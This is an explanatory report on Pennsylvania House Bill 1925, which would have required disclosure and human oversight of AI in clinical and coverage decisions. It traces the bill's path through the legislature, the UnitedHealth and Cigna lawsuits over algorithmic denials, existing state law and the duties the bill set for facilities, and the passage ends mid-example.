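# Pennsylvania House Bill 1925 on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care

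## What is House Bill 1925, and what became of it?

House Bill 1925 was a Pennsylvania bill on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. It would have required hospitals, clinics and other care facilities to tell patients when AI is used in clinical decisions, and health insurers to tell members when it is used in coverage decisions. AI could have informed a doctor's judgment or an insurer's decision to deny coverage, but it could not have replaced the human professional responsible for either. Every organization using AI in these ways would have had to attest to the state each year that it was complying. The state House of Representatives passed the bill by 144 votes to 59 on 30 September 2026. The Senate took no recorded vote on it, and the bill lapsed when the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November.

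The bill has three chapters, and a different state department would enforce each. The Department of Health's chapter covers facilities, a term the bill uses for nearly any place that provides health care, from a hospital or nursing home to a laboratory or doctor's office. The chapter's rules apply when a facility uses AI for clinical decision making. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1925* (2026), as amended by a House committee, defines clinical decision making as a health care provider's professional judgment about a patient's medical care and treatment.

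The Insurance Department would enforce the chapter on health insurers, which applies to utilization review, an insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary and covered by the policy. Utilization review done before the patient receives care is called prior authorization. The remaining chapter sets nearly the same rules for managed care plans, the private plans that the state pays to run Medical Assistance (Pennsylvania's Medicaid program) and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). The Department of Human Services would oversee those plans. The bill shortens Medical Assistance to "MA", which elsewhere in health policy usually means Medicare Advantage.

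### How a bill becomes law in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of 203 members and a Senate of 50. A bill starts in one chamber, whose leaders refer it to a committee. If the committee approves the bill, with or without changes, the whole chamber must consider it on three separate days. First consideration is a formality. On second consideration, members can amend the bill from the floor. The House then sends the bill to its Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost, before third consideration, which ends with the vote on passage. The other chamber then repeats these steps. Both chambers must pass identical wording before the governor can sign or veto the bill, so a change in the second chamber sends it back to the first for another vote.

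Pennsylvania reprints a bill under a new printer's number each time its wording changes. House Bill 1925 has three: No. 2403, the text the sponsors introduced; No. 3349, the committee's version of May 2026; and No. 3963, the version the House passed.

### From insurance claims to health care as a whole

The main sponsor, Rep. Arvind Venkat, is a Democrat from Allegheny County and an emergency physician. His first bill on the subject, House Bill 1663, was narrower and dealt only with health insurers' review of claims. The House Insurance Committee held an informational hearing on it on 1 October, apparently in 2024. According to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Venkat legislation to regulate use of artificial intelligence*, the bill would have made insurers disclose their use of AI to clinicians, subscribers and the public. It would also have classed the algorithms as clinical review criteria,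 which existing law requires insurers to ground in clinical evidence. A professional reviewing a claim after an AI system had first reviewed it would have had to open and examine the patient's record and document the reasons before the insurer could deny the claim.

The most demanding part of House Bill 1663 would have required insurers to submit their algorithms and training data to the Insurance Department, which would have had to certify that these minimized the risk of bias and followed evidence-based guidelines. The bill did not become law, and its successor let the companies vouch for their own software.

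Venkat and four colleagues announced that successor on 28 July 2025. Three of the four also came from health care: Tarik Khan of Philadelphia and Bridget Kosierowski of Lackawanna County are nurses, and Greg Scott of Montgomery County is an emergency medical technician. The fourth, Joe Hogan of Bucks County, was the only Republican among the five. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *State lawmakers to introduce bipartisan legislation* describes their proposal, which would cover hospitals and clinicians as well as insurers. The lawmakers argued that patients and the public should know how these organizations use AI, and that a person should make the final decision, based on an individual assessment, so that clinicians do not rely too heavily on the software. They also argued that organizations should attest that they had minimized the kinds of bias and discrimination that state law already prohibits,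 and should supply evidence of how they had reached that conclusion.

The sponsors stressed different dangers. Khan was angry about insurance denials that no human had made. Scott worried that an algorithm cannot fully take in a person's history and needs, and Venkat said there was already evidence of AI reinforcing bias in health care. None of them proposed to keep AI out of medicine, and Venkat has spoken of seeing its value in practice. He later told KYW Newsradio, in *AI health care regulation bill advances out of Pennsylvania House committee*, that the difficulty with AI is that it "purports to approach human intelligence" while working as a black box.

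The five introduced House Bill 1925 on 6 October 2025, and it went to the House Communications and Technology Committee. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *State lawmakers introduce bipartisan legislation to regulate the use of artificial intelligence* shows that by then the plan had added the Department of Human Services to the two departments that the July announcement named as recipients of attestations. LegiScan's *PA HB1925*, an entry in a bill-tracking service, lists 29 Democratic and three Republican sponsors and therefore labels the bill "strong partisan", though the votes were much less partisan than that.

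The committee held a three-hour hearing on 15 December 2025, days after President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Witnesses came from the consumer group Public Citizen, the Insurance Department, the attorney general's office, hospitals, doctors' and nurses' organizations, and insurers. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House Communications & Technology Committee holds hearing on bill to establish guardrails* also lists written testimony from the state's other two health-related departments and from trade groups for insurers, hospitals, technology companies and medical device makers. Nearly everyone the bill would affect had a chance to comment on the introduced text before the committee rewrote it.

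At the hearing, officials from the attorney general's office said they receive complaints from patients who fear that AI denied their claims without any human consideration, according to Trusted Local News' *AI regulation bill gets notes in Pennsylvania*. The state's hospital association, HAP, however, asked for "commonsense regulations" that leave room for innovation. HAP's *House Committee Hearing Focuses on AI in Health Care* (2025) quotes one speaker's forecast that AI would recover 400,000 hours of clinicians' time that year.

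Sen. Nick Pisciottano, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the Senate on 9 January 2026. Its nine cosponsors included Jay Costa, the Senate Democrats' leader, and one Republican, Elder Vogel. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1113* (2026) follows the House bill as introduced almost word for word, so it contains none of the House's later changes. The Senate sent it to the Institutional Sustainability and Innovation Committee, where it stayed. The House bill eventually went to the same committee.

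### The committee's rewrite

The Communications and Technology Committee took up House Bill 1925 on 5 May 2026, the day the Shapiro administration announced a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. All 26 members voted for an amendment, A03160, that replaced much of the text. The committee then approved the amended bill by 19 votes to 7, with five Republicans joining all 14 Democrats in favor. The other seven Republicans voted no, so their votes for the amendment show only that they preferred the new wording to the old.

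The amendment changed the yearly compliance statement most. The introduced text would have required a facility or insurer to summarize what its algorithms did, provide their logic or a decision tree, describe each set of training data and its source, explain how it oversaw the system, and supply evidence that it complied. The committee replaced all of this with an attestation of compliance. It also removed the departments' annual public reports compiling the filings, and it made confidential any documents that the departments collect in their oversight. The sponsors had promised that evidence would be supplied routinely, but under the committee's version a facility or insurer would supply it only if a department asked.

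The committee's changes also helped companies that sell AI systems. The introduced bill applied to them directly, whereas the committee's version makes the hospital, insurer or plan responsible for ensuring that a purchased system complies.

Other changes made the bill stricter, or at least more specific. The committee added nursing homes to the list of facilities and required organizations to review their AI's performance at least quarterly instead of "periodically". Disclosures would have to be in plain language. Organizations would need written policies and a governance structure for AI, and would have to keep records for at least five years. The amendment also barred employers from penalizing a clinician solely for disagreeing with an AI recommendation, and gave similar protection to the professionals who review claims for insurers. Without such a rule, professionals could find it hard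 to carry out a duty to exercise independent judgment if their employers preferred that they agree with the AI.

Rep. Jason Ortitay of Washington County, the committee's senior Republican, was one of the five who crossed party lines to vote for the bill. "I want to keep the process moving," he said, on the understanding that members would continue working on the bill over the following month. He did not present his vote as an endorsement of the text. Other supporters also had doubts. KYW Newsradio reported that some wondered whether the bill would hold back medical progress, while others thought it was too narrow because it dealt with AI only in health care.

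### Passage in the House

The further work took nearly five months. The House set the bill aside on the day of the committee vote and took it up again on 25 June. In *Oppose H.B. 1925*, a 29 June memo from the state's Chamber of Business and Industry, Riggleman (2026) urged members to vote no and expected them to consider the bill that week. They did not. Neither chamber held votes in the two and a half months before 28 September, according to *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026).

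On 29 September the House adopted a floor amendment, A04011, by 203 votes to 0. The next day, the Appropriations Committee cleared the bill 37-0 and the House passed it.

Amendment A04011 turned the committee's text into Printer's No. 3963. LegiScan records the vote on the amendment but not what it changed. The outline of the bill survived. The official title still lists the same three chapters and three departments. Ford Turner's report on the passed bill, *PA moves on AI use in healthcare* in Chestnut Hill Local, describes the main duties already present in May: disclosure to patients, yearly compliance statements, human review before an insurer ends benefits, and protection for professionals who contradict the AI. The unanimous vote also suggests that the amendment settled objections rather than starting a new fight, though this is an inference. The sections that follow take finer details,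 such as deadlines and dollar amounts, from the committee's text, No. 3349, and some of them may differ in No. 3963.

All 103 Democrats and 41 of the 100 Republicans voted yes on final passage. In committee, five of 12 Republicans had voted yes, which is about the same share. The months of negotiation and the unanimous amendment seem to have preserved Republican support without increasing it much.

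Venkat argued on the floor that the public does not trust companies to use AI for its benefit, and that nothing in the bill would prevent innovation. Ortitay, the leading Republican supporter, voted yes again, and again counted on a later stage to improve the text. He called the bill a "solid first, balanced step" but granted that it was not perfect and that the Senate could change it. He said the status quo was not acceptable. Pennsylvania patients have no legal right to know whether AI plays a part in their care, and Ortitay argued for the bill largely on the grounds that it would give them one. In the same week the House passed a resolution against federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI.

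### The Senate and the end of the session

The bill reached the Senate on 30 September, and the Senate referred it to the Institutional Sustainability and Innovation Committee on 14 October. LegiScan's record as of 7 November shows no hearing, vote or amendment after that referral.

Lack of time explains only part of this. Lawmakers were wrapping up the session by 22 October, which left about a week for a committee vote, three days of consideration on the floor and, if senators changed anything, another vote in the House. But the committee had already had the companion bill, Senate Bill 1113, for nine months, so it could have taken up the subject without waiting for the House.

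Like House Bill 1925, other measures with support in both parties regularly stalled between the Democratic House and the Republican Senate. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) reports that the House passed a series of bills to regulate data centers and the Senate passed none of them. *As Pennsylvania's Legislature Wraps Up Its Session, Many Bipartisan Bills Are Poised to Fail* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the General Assembly was on course to pass its fewest individual bills in a session since at least 1973. The public record does not establish whether Republican senators objected to House Bill 1925 itself or simply never got to it.

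Under the state constitution, representatives' two-year terms begin on 1 December after an election. The 2025-26 session therefore ended on 30 November 2026, and bills that had not passed both chambers expired. The House's 144 votes do not carry over, so reviving the proposal requires introducing a new bill, under a new number, and taking it through both chambers.

The new bill would go to a Senate under Democratic control. In the election of 3 November, Democrats won a 26-24 majority there and at least 111 seats in the House (Skillman, 2026, *Pennsylvania Senate flips to Democrats, giving Shapiro a trifecta*). With Gov. Josh Shapiro returning for a second term, the party will hold the governorship and both chambers for the first time in more than three decades (CBS News, 2026, *Pennsylvania Democrats complete trifecta for 1st time in over 30 years*). The majority party chooses the committee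 chairs and decides which bills reach the floor, and House Bill 1925 stopped at those points. Costa also put his name to the Senate companion, which helps.

However, a bill needs 26 votes to pass the Senate, which is exactly the number of Democrats, so they could not lose a single member without Republican help. The support of 41 House Republicans suggests that some Senate Republicans would vote for the bill, but only if the new text stays close to the one the House Republicans supported. Returning to the introduced version, with its detailed filings and public reports, might please patient advocates but lose those votes.

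It is unclear whether anyone will reintroduce the bill soon. The headlines on Venkat's official news page, Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Rep. Arvind Venkat*, run to 20 November and mention no plan to do so. That is only weak evidence that he has no such plan, since he announced the last version about seven months into a session. Other priorities led the news after the election. WHYY's *Shapiro outlines Pa. policy plans after Democrats take control in Harrisburg* (2026) lists a $15 minimum wage, money for public transit and legal recreational marijuana. The committee's text would take effect one year after enactment, so a new bill with the same clause, signed in 2027, would not bind hospitals or insurers until 2028.

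## How is AI used in care and coverage decisions, and what did Pennsylvania law already require?

Hospitals and insurers in Pennsylvania already use AI every day, under laws that mostly do not mention it. Much of this software handles paperwork, but some affects how soon a doctor sees a scan showing a dangerous condition, or whether an insurer keeps paying for a patient's nursing home stay.

### AI in hospitals and doctors' offices

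AI note-taking tools record and transcribe a doctor's conversation with a patient, then draft the entry for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Similar software drafts replies to questions patients send through a hospital's website, for a clinician to edit and send. Neither tool recommends a treatment, but an error the clinician misses can still do harm, for example if another doctor later relies on a wrong dose in the record.

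Hospitals value AI partly for the time it saves. At the December 2025 hearing, David Vega, chief medical officer of the hospital system WellSpan Health, forecast 400,000 recovered hours, which his written testimony, as quoted by HAP, said clinicians could move from administrative work to patients. Trusted Local News reported only 4,000 hours from the same hearing. The written testimony is probably more reliable, but either figure would be WellSpan's own forecast.

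Other tools read medical images. The software analyzes a scan soon after the hospital takes it, and if it detects signs of a brain bleed or a blood clot in the lung, it can move the scan to the front of the queue so that the radiologist reads it sooner. Vega told the hearing that AI had analyzed more than 200,000 scans, saved 900 hours of delay and sped up care for over 10,000 patients with critical conditions that were not otherwise visible, according to Trusted Local News. That is an average of about five minutes saved for each of those patients, which can matter to someone with a brain bleed, but the figures do not show how many patients recovered better because of it.

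Hospitals can also use software to calculate the risk that a patient will get worse, based on vital signs, test results and medical history. The software alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. A low threshold produces many false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore, while a high one misses patients who need help.

Almost all of these uses involve some human oversight, and a professional has to sign off on the final decision. But at the hearing, Maureen May, president of the Pennsylvania Association of Staff Nurses and Allied Professionals, a union, said that 89% of respondents in a survey of its members did not trust their employers to implement AI responsibly, and that health care workers had almost no part in decisions about AI at the bedside. A union's survey of its own members may not represent nurses in general, and it measures trust in employers, not how well the software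 works. The result is still relevant because hospitals rely on these workers to catch the software's mistakes.

### How software can enter a coverage denial

A coverage decision usually begins when the doctor's office sends the insurer two codes, one for the procedure and one for the diagnosis, along with medical records if the insurer requires them. The office sends these before the care as a prior authorization request, or afterward as a claim for payment. Software compares the codes and records with the insurer's criteria and can immediately approve requests and claims that clearly meet them. The insurer's nurses and doctors review the rest and approve them, ask for more information or deny them. Patients can appeal a denial.

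Insurance Commissioner Michael Humphreys gave a similar account at the hearing. According to Trusted Local News, he said that insurers are currently expected to have a professional review any claim recommended for denial, and that AI speeds up approvals.

The software can still influence a denial that a person signs. Its initial sorting determines which requests a reviewer examines. It may attach a recommendation or prediction, which a reviewer with a long queue can accept without question. It may also group many doubtful claims into a batch that a doctor can reject together. Disputes are therefore usually about how much thought the person who signed the denial gave to the decision. That is the main issue in lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna, two of the country's largest health insurers.

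### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict is a tool for estimating what care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, is a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth uses the tool for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. The families of two members who had died sued in November 2023 in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment for nursing home care.

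The most specific allegation about how this worked comes from the health news outlet STAT, as described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, an employee who concluded that a patient needed another week could not act on that without missing the goal, so the estimate would in effect have become a limit. A goal for the average across many patients would have left more room for judgment.

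UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that nH Predict is a guide that helps the company inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

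Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law preempts them, meaning it displaces state law on the subject. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken that promise.

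The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) addresses what UnitedHealth must disclose. The magistrate judge cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the algorithm may have contributed to the increase, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, so the finding cannot separate their effects. It also does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

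The documents that UnitedHealth must now produce could help answer those questions. They include records of how nH Predict works, what benefits the company expected from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. The company must also name the tool's developers and hand over any projected savings on this kind of care, along with records of its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool. It must also produce records about performance reviews, pay and discipline for the employees who recommend how much care to cover. Those records should show whether the goal that STAT described existed and how managers enforced it. The judge did not order UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, finding them irrelevant to a breach-of-contract claim.

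The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage, or whether the families can represent other members in a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs argue that members would not have paid as much for their insurance had they known about nH Predict. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company could have raised this defense years earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

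### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's simpler system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether a procedure matches the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that the system let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

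Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they describe the practice as denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna called ProPublica's article misleading and said the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In a statement that Hilton quotes in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said only "a small subset" of services goes through PxDx. That may well be true, but it does not address how doctors handled the claims that did.

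Cigna (2025), in its formal answer to the complaint, also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. It is less clear whether PxDx is AI, since a program that looks up pairs of codes in a table does not learn or predict anything. But a doctor can approve its results just as carelessly as those of a sophisticated model, so a law that covers only AI could miss some of the practices that led people to want such a law.

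Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss at the end of March 2025. He found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. Some of them could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Drozd relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In both lawsuits, the insurer's own commitment to human review was an important reason the case could proceed. An insurer that made no such commitment would be harder to sue in this way, which is one argument for requiring human review by statute.

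Only two named plaintiffs remain, after a third withdrew in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses' testimony will also be used in a similar class action in Connecticut. The two sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs request class certification by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so neither the Cigna case nor the UnitedHealth case is likely to produce a verdict before the end of 2027. Neither case will determine what Pennsylvania law requires.

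### What Pennsylvania law already required

Pennsylvania's main statute on utilization review is Act 68 of 1998, which the legislature amended substantially through Act 146 of 2022. Under the statute, only a licensed physician can deny payment after utilization review, except that a psychologist can do so for some behavioral health care. The insurer must give the decision in writing, with the clinical reasons. The 2022 amendments set deadlines for prior authorization, such as 72 hours for urgent medical services and 15 days for other ones. They also let the patient's doctor discuss a denial with a reviewer. A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer can ask the Insurance Department for a review by an independent organization.

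The statute therefore bars the insurers it covers from letting software deny care on medical grounds with no doctor involved. It is much less clear whether it would stop a practice like the one ProPublica described, in which a doctor signed each denial. Venkat evidently doubted that it would, since House Bill 1663 would have explicitly required opening the patient's record.

The statute also leaves out many insured Pennsylvanians. It does not govern Medicare Advantage plans, the kind at issue in the nH Predict case, because federal law governs them. It also does not govern self-insured plans, in which an employer pays claims from its own funds, often hiring an insurance company to process them. The federal benefits law ERISA mostly overrides state insurance rules for those plans.

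The Insurance Department addressed AI directly in Notice 2024-04, issued on 6 April 2024 to all insurers operating in the state, not just health insurers. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Insurance Department announces guidance on insurers' use of AI* (2024) quotes its main point, that decisions made or supported by AI "must comply with all applicable insurance laws and regulations", including the laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination.

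The notice follows a model that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organization of state regulators, adopted in December 2023. PropertyCasualty360's *Pennsylvania issues AI guidelines for state-licensed insurers* (2024) quotes the notice's warning that AI can be inaccurate, discriminate unfairly, expose data and be hard to explain, along with its statement that insurers should act to minimize these risks. According to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Issues Guidance on Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the notice recommends best practices for acquiring, developing and using AI, and lists the information that the department may request in an investigation or examination. The list is useful because it gives insurers a reason to keep records. But the recommended practices are not legal duties, so an insurer that skipped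 them would break the law only if its conduct also violated some other rule.

Hospitals and doctors had no equivalent notice. A doctor who follows bad advice from software remains responsible for the patient's care, so the state licensing board can discipline the doctor and the patient can sue for malpractice. Pennsylvania's Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law of 1968 prohibits deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can enforce it against a company that misleads people about its use of AI, but a hospital that stays silent about its software has not clearly deceived anyone. These laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, and none requires a hospital to check regularly that an AI system still performs well.

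Venkat has said that no Pennsylvania law or regulation is specific to AI in health care. That is literally true of the rules above. The utilization review statute is specific to health care but was not written for AI, while the Insurance Department's notice is specific to AI but covers every kind of insurance and is guidance, not a regulation. This does not mean that AI in health care was unregulated. For insurers especially, the bill would restate and tighten an existing rule about human review. Its requirement to tell patients about AI would be the larger change.

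### What a patient could find out

Trusted Local News reports that the complaints the attorney general's office described at the hearing, about AI denying claims with no human involved, are difficult to investigate. The number of complaints could also overstate or understate how often this happens, because patients who suspect AI may be wrong, and others may never learn that software flagged their claims. The complaints don't contradict Humphreys either, since a professional may have reviewed every one of these denials, as the commissioner expects, but given some of them almost no attention.

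A patient whose insurer denies a claim can learn the clinical reason for the denial and can appeal without knowing whether AI played a part, which may be enough for someone who mainly wants the treatment. But Pennsylvania law gives the patient no right to learn whether software flagged the claim, what it recommended, how often reviewers reject its recommendations or how long the reviewer spent on the file. The Insurance Department can ask an insurer about its AI systems, but that does not give the patient the answers. A lawsuit can force an insurer to disclose some of this information, but the process is slow. The order requiring UnitedHealth to explain how nH Predict works came almost 28 months after the families sued.

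Hospital patients have less information about whether AI was used in their care, because they usually receive no letter that would prompt them to ask. They can request their medical records or ask their doctor, but the records may not show that software drafted a note or flagged a scan, and the doctor may not know. Pennsylvania's informed-consent statute requires doctors to explain the risks and alternatives of certain procedures, such as surgery and chemotherapy, but not to mention AI that helped them reach the diagnosis.

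## What would hospitals and clinics have to do?

The bill's chapter on facilities (proposed Chapter 35 of Title 35 of Pennsylvania's statutes) would give patients some of the information they now lack. It would also require hospitals and clinics to check the AI they use in clinical decisions, even if no patient has complained or sued.

### Who and what the chapter covers

The committee's text, which the Pennsylvania General Assembly printed in May 2026, defines a facility as any "health care setting or institution providing health care services". It lists nine kinds after the word "including", so a place not on the list can still qualify. The broadest of the nine is the provider's office. In the introduced text, this meant an office or clinic that employed a licensed physician, physician assistant or nurse practitioner, or that one of them owned. The committee extended it to every kind of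 licensed health care provider, which adds the offices of dentists, psychologists and physical therapists who work without a physician.

Six days before the committee vote, the Pennsylvania Dental Association (2026), which has about 4,700 members, wrote to the committee's chair that AI bills are often unclear about whether they apply to dentistry, and that the proposed amendment resolved this. The association also argued that small practices should not have to file the same compliance statements as large hospital systems. It expected that, under the amended bill, the Department of Health would write suitable rules for each kind of provider. The department could tailor the yearly filing, because it would prescribe the form, but the underlying duties are the same for everyone. A dentist working alone with software that analyzes X-rays would need written AI policies and quarterly reviews, just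 as a hospital would.

The definition of a health care provider leaves out people who provide emergency services for a licensed ambulance agency, so paramedics would not get the chapter's protection for clinicians who disagree with AI.

Most of the duties apply only when a facility uses AI for clinical decision making. The introduced text (Pennsylvania General Assembly, October 2025) defined this as a process of gathering information, diagnosing and planning treatment, and extended the duty to tell patients about AI use to "other similar tasks". ATA Action (2025), the advocacy affiliate of the American Telemedicine Association, objected that facilities could not know which tasks were similar enough. The committee deleted the phrase and redefined clinical decision making as a matter of professional judgment. The new definition no longer mentions gathering information, so it is unclear whether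 it covers a chatbot that asks about a patient's symptoms before a visit and summarizes the answers for the doctor.

The state hospital association, HAP, had also asked for clear definitions of AI. The committee kept the original definition, which covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and added definitions of an AI "model" and an AI "system". A model is "a conceptual or mathematical representation of abstracted phenomena", which is unlikely to help a hospital lawyer decide whether a particular product counts. The definition of a system is more useful because it includes the "personnel in the workflow". A hospital reviewing a system's performance would therefore arguably have to check how its staff respond to the software as well as how accurate the software is.

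### What patients would be told

A facility would have to tell its patients, in plain language, if it uses or will use AI for clinical decision making. The notice would go on the facility's website and in "all related written communications". The chapter does not define "related", and it leaves the nature and frequency of disclosure to the Department of Health. The department could accept a standard sentence in the admission papers, or it could require a notice each time AI contributes to a diagnosis.

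A facility could comply with a general notice that it uses AI, unless the department required something more specific. The text therefore guarantees less than Rep. Ortitay's statement to the House that when AI is "helping make decisions about your care, you will be told". The chapter does not require anyone to tell a patient what the software recommended or whether the doctor followed it, and it gives patients no right to refuse the use of AI.

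Chestnut Hill Local carried the story of a Hummelstown retiree who suspected that AI was behind changes to his prescription and repeated deliveries of medical supplies he had not ordered. Under the bill, he could have learned that his clinic used AI in clinical decisions, but not whether AI had changed his prescription. The chapter probably would not have covered the deliveries or the charges for them, because it exempts administrative tools.

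A separate, more specific rule would cover AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, whether written or spoken, including emails and automated phone calls about test results. Each message would have to include a clear and conspicuous disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human provider or another suitable employee. The rule would apply whether or not the facility uses the AI for clinical decision making.

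The facility can leave the label off if the message concerns only administrative matters, such as scheduling or billing, or if a human health care provider has individually read, reviewed and approved it. The committee added "approved" to the bill's original wording. "Individually" should rule out approving messages in batches. A receptionist's approval would not be enough, because a provider must be someone the state licenses, certifies or otherwise regulates to provide care.

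The second exception exists because a clinician who approves a message takes responsibility for it, much as a doctor does when signing a letter that an assistant drafted. But a patient cannot tell whether the clinician read the draft carefully or only glanced at it. The chapter does not require the clinician to document the review, so the Department of Health might not be able to tell either.

### The duties of responsible use

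The chapter's other duties apply to "each instance" in which a facility uses AI for clinical decision making. One is that the AI must not supersede a human provider's clinical decision. The committee's ban on penalizing clinicians who disagree with the AI supports this duty.

The ban applies only if the disagreement is the sole reason for the penalty, which weakens it. A hospital could say it disciplined a doctor for working slowly, even if the doctor was slow because of checking the software's advice. The ban also protects only disagreements about clinical decisions, so it would not clearly protect a nurse who refused to use a tool or criticized it publicly. Still, it would give clinicians something to cite when an employer pressed them to follow the software.

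Nurses, emergency physicians and the consumer group Public Citizen supported the bill. Rep. Kosierowski, a cosponsor who has been a nurse for nearly 30 years, argued in a Pennsylvania House Democrats statement that AI makes experienced doctors and nurses more necessary because they have to assess its accuracy and make sure bias has not influenced its findings.

#### Discrimination

The AI and its training data must not discriminate against patients, directly or indirectly, in violation of federal or state law. Software can discriminate indirectly by disadvantaging a group without using race or disability as an input. For example, a program that estimates medical need from past spending will underestimate the needs of people who could not afford care. This duty would not protect any new group or prohibit any practice that is now lawful. Its main effect would be to make facilities look for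 discrimination and attest each year that their AI complies.

The committee's text leaves out stronger wording that the Pennsylvania Dental Association wanted, which would have required that AI models and training "not disadvantage vulnerable populations through misdiagnosis, denial of coverage, or algorithmic exclusion". This wording could have protected people whom discrimination law often does not, such as poor or rural patients. It would also have been very hard to satisfy, since a diagnostic tool will usually make somewhat more errors for some groups than for others. A duty to measure and reduce those differences might have served the dentists' purpose better, but the committee's text does not include that either.

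Facilities would also have to apply AI "fairly and equitably", including by following any regulations or guidance from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services. The chapter does not define fairness or equity. Because the duty is tied to federal guidance, its requirements could change with each presidential administration.

#### Quarterly review

Facilities would have to review and revise their AI at least quarterly to maximize its accuracy and reliability. Each review would have to cover the AI's performance, use and outcomes.

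Read literally, the wording requires hospitals to both review and revise their AI every quarter, even if the review finds nothing wrong. A hospital usually cannot alter a product it buys, and a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device may need to seek review again from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices. The sensible reading is that a hospital must review the AI every quarter and change the AI, or how the hospital uses it, when the results call for a change. The department could say so in its guidance.

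#### Patient data

A facility may not use patient data beyond the AI's "intended and stated purpose". ATA Action considered the introduced version too restrictive because it did not let patients consent to other uses, such as research. The committee added two exceptions. One allows other uses with informed consent, in almost the same words that ATA Action had proposed. The other allows any use that federal or state law already authorizes.

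Another exception lets facilities use de-identified or aggregated data to research, develop or improve AI. ATA Action's draft would have required such use to be consistent with state law and federal health privacy rules. The committee's exception omits that condition, but those laws would still apply. With all these exceptions, the duty adds little to existing privacy law.

The dentists also asked for provisions on keeping AI systems secure and handling data breaches. The committee did not add any to this chapter.

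#### Risk of harm

The AI must not create "foreseeable, material risks of harm to the patient". Almost every clinical tool carries some risk like this. A program that looks for brain bleeds will miss some, and a radiologist who relies on it may be slower to open those scans. The text does not let a facility weigh this risk against the benefit to other patients, or against the errors doctors make without the tool. A regulator who applied the sentence literally could object to software that saves lives overall. The word "create" leaves room for a more reasonable reading, in which a hospital answers for dangers the AI adds but not for every illness it fails to catch. The bill would have been clearer on this point if it had compared the risk with that of care without the tool.

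#### Internal governance

Each facility would need written policies and a governance structure for AI, along with a reasonable process for checking that it complies. A large hospital might set up a committee of doctors, nurses, lawyers and software specialists, while a small clinic might put one person in charge.

The chapter does not specify who must take part in governance. A hospital could meet the requirement with a committee of only executives, which would not resolve the nurses' union's complaint that health care workers have almost no say over AI at the bedside.

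### One hospital, three tools

Suppose a hospital uses AI to warn of sepsis, take notes during appointments and draft replies to patients' messages. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection, can damage the organs and kill a patient within hours.

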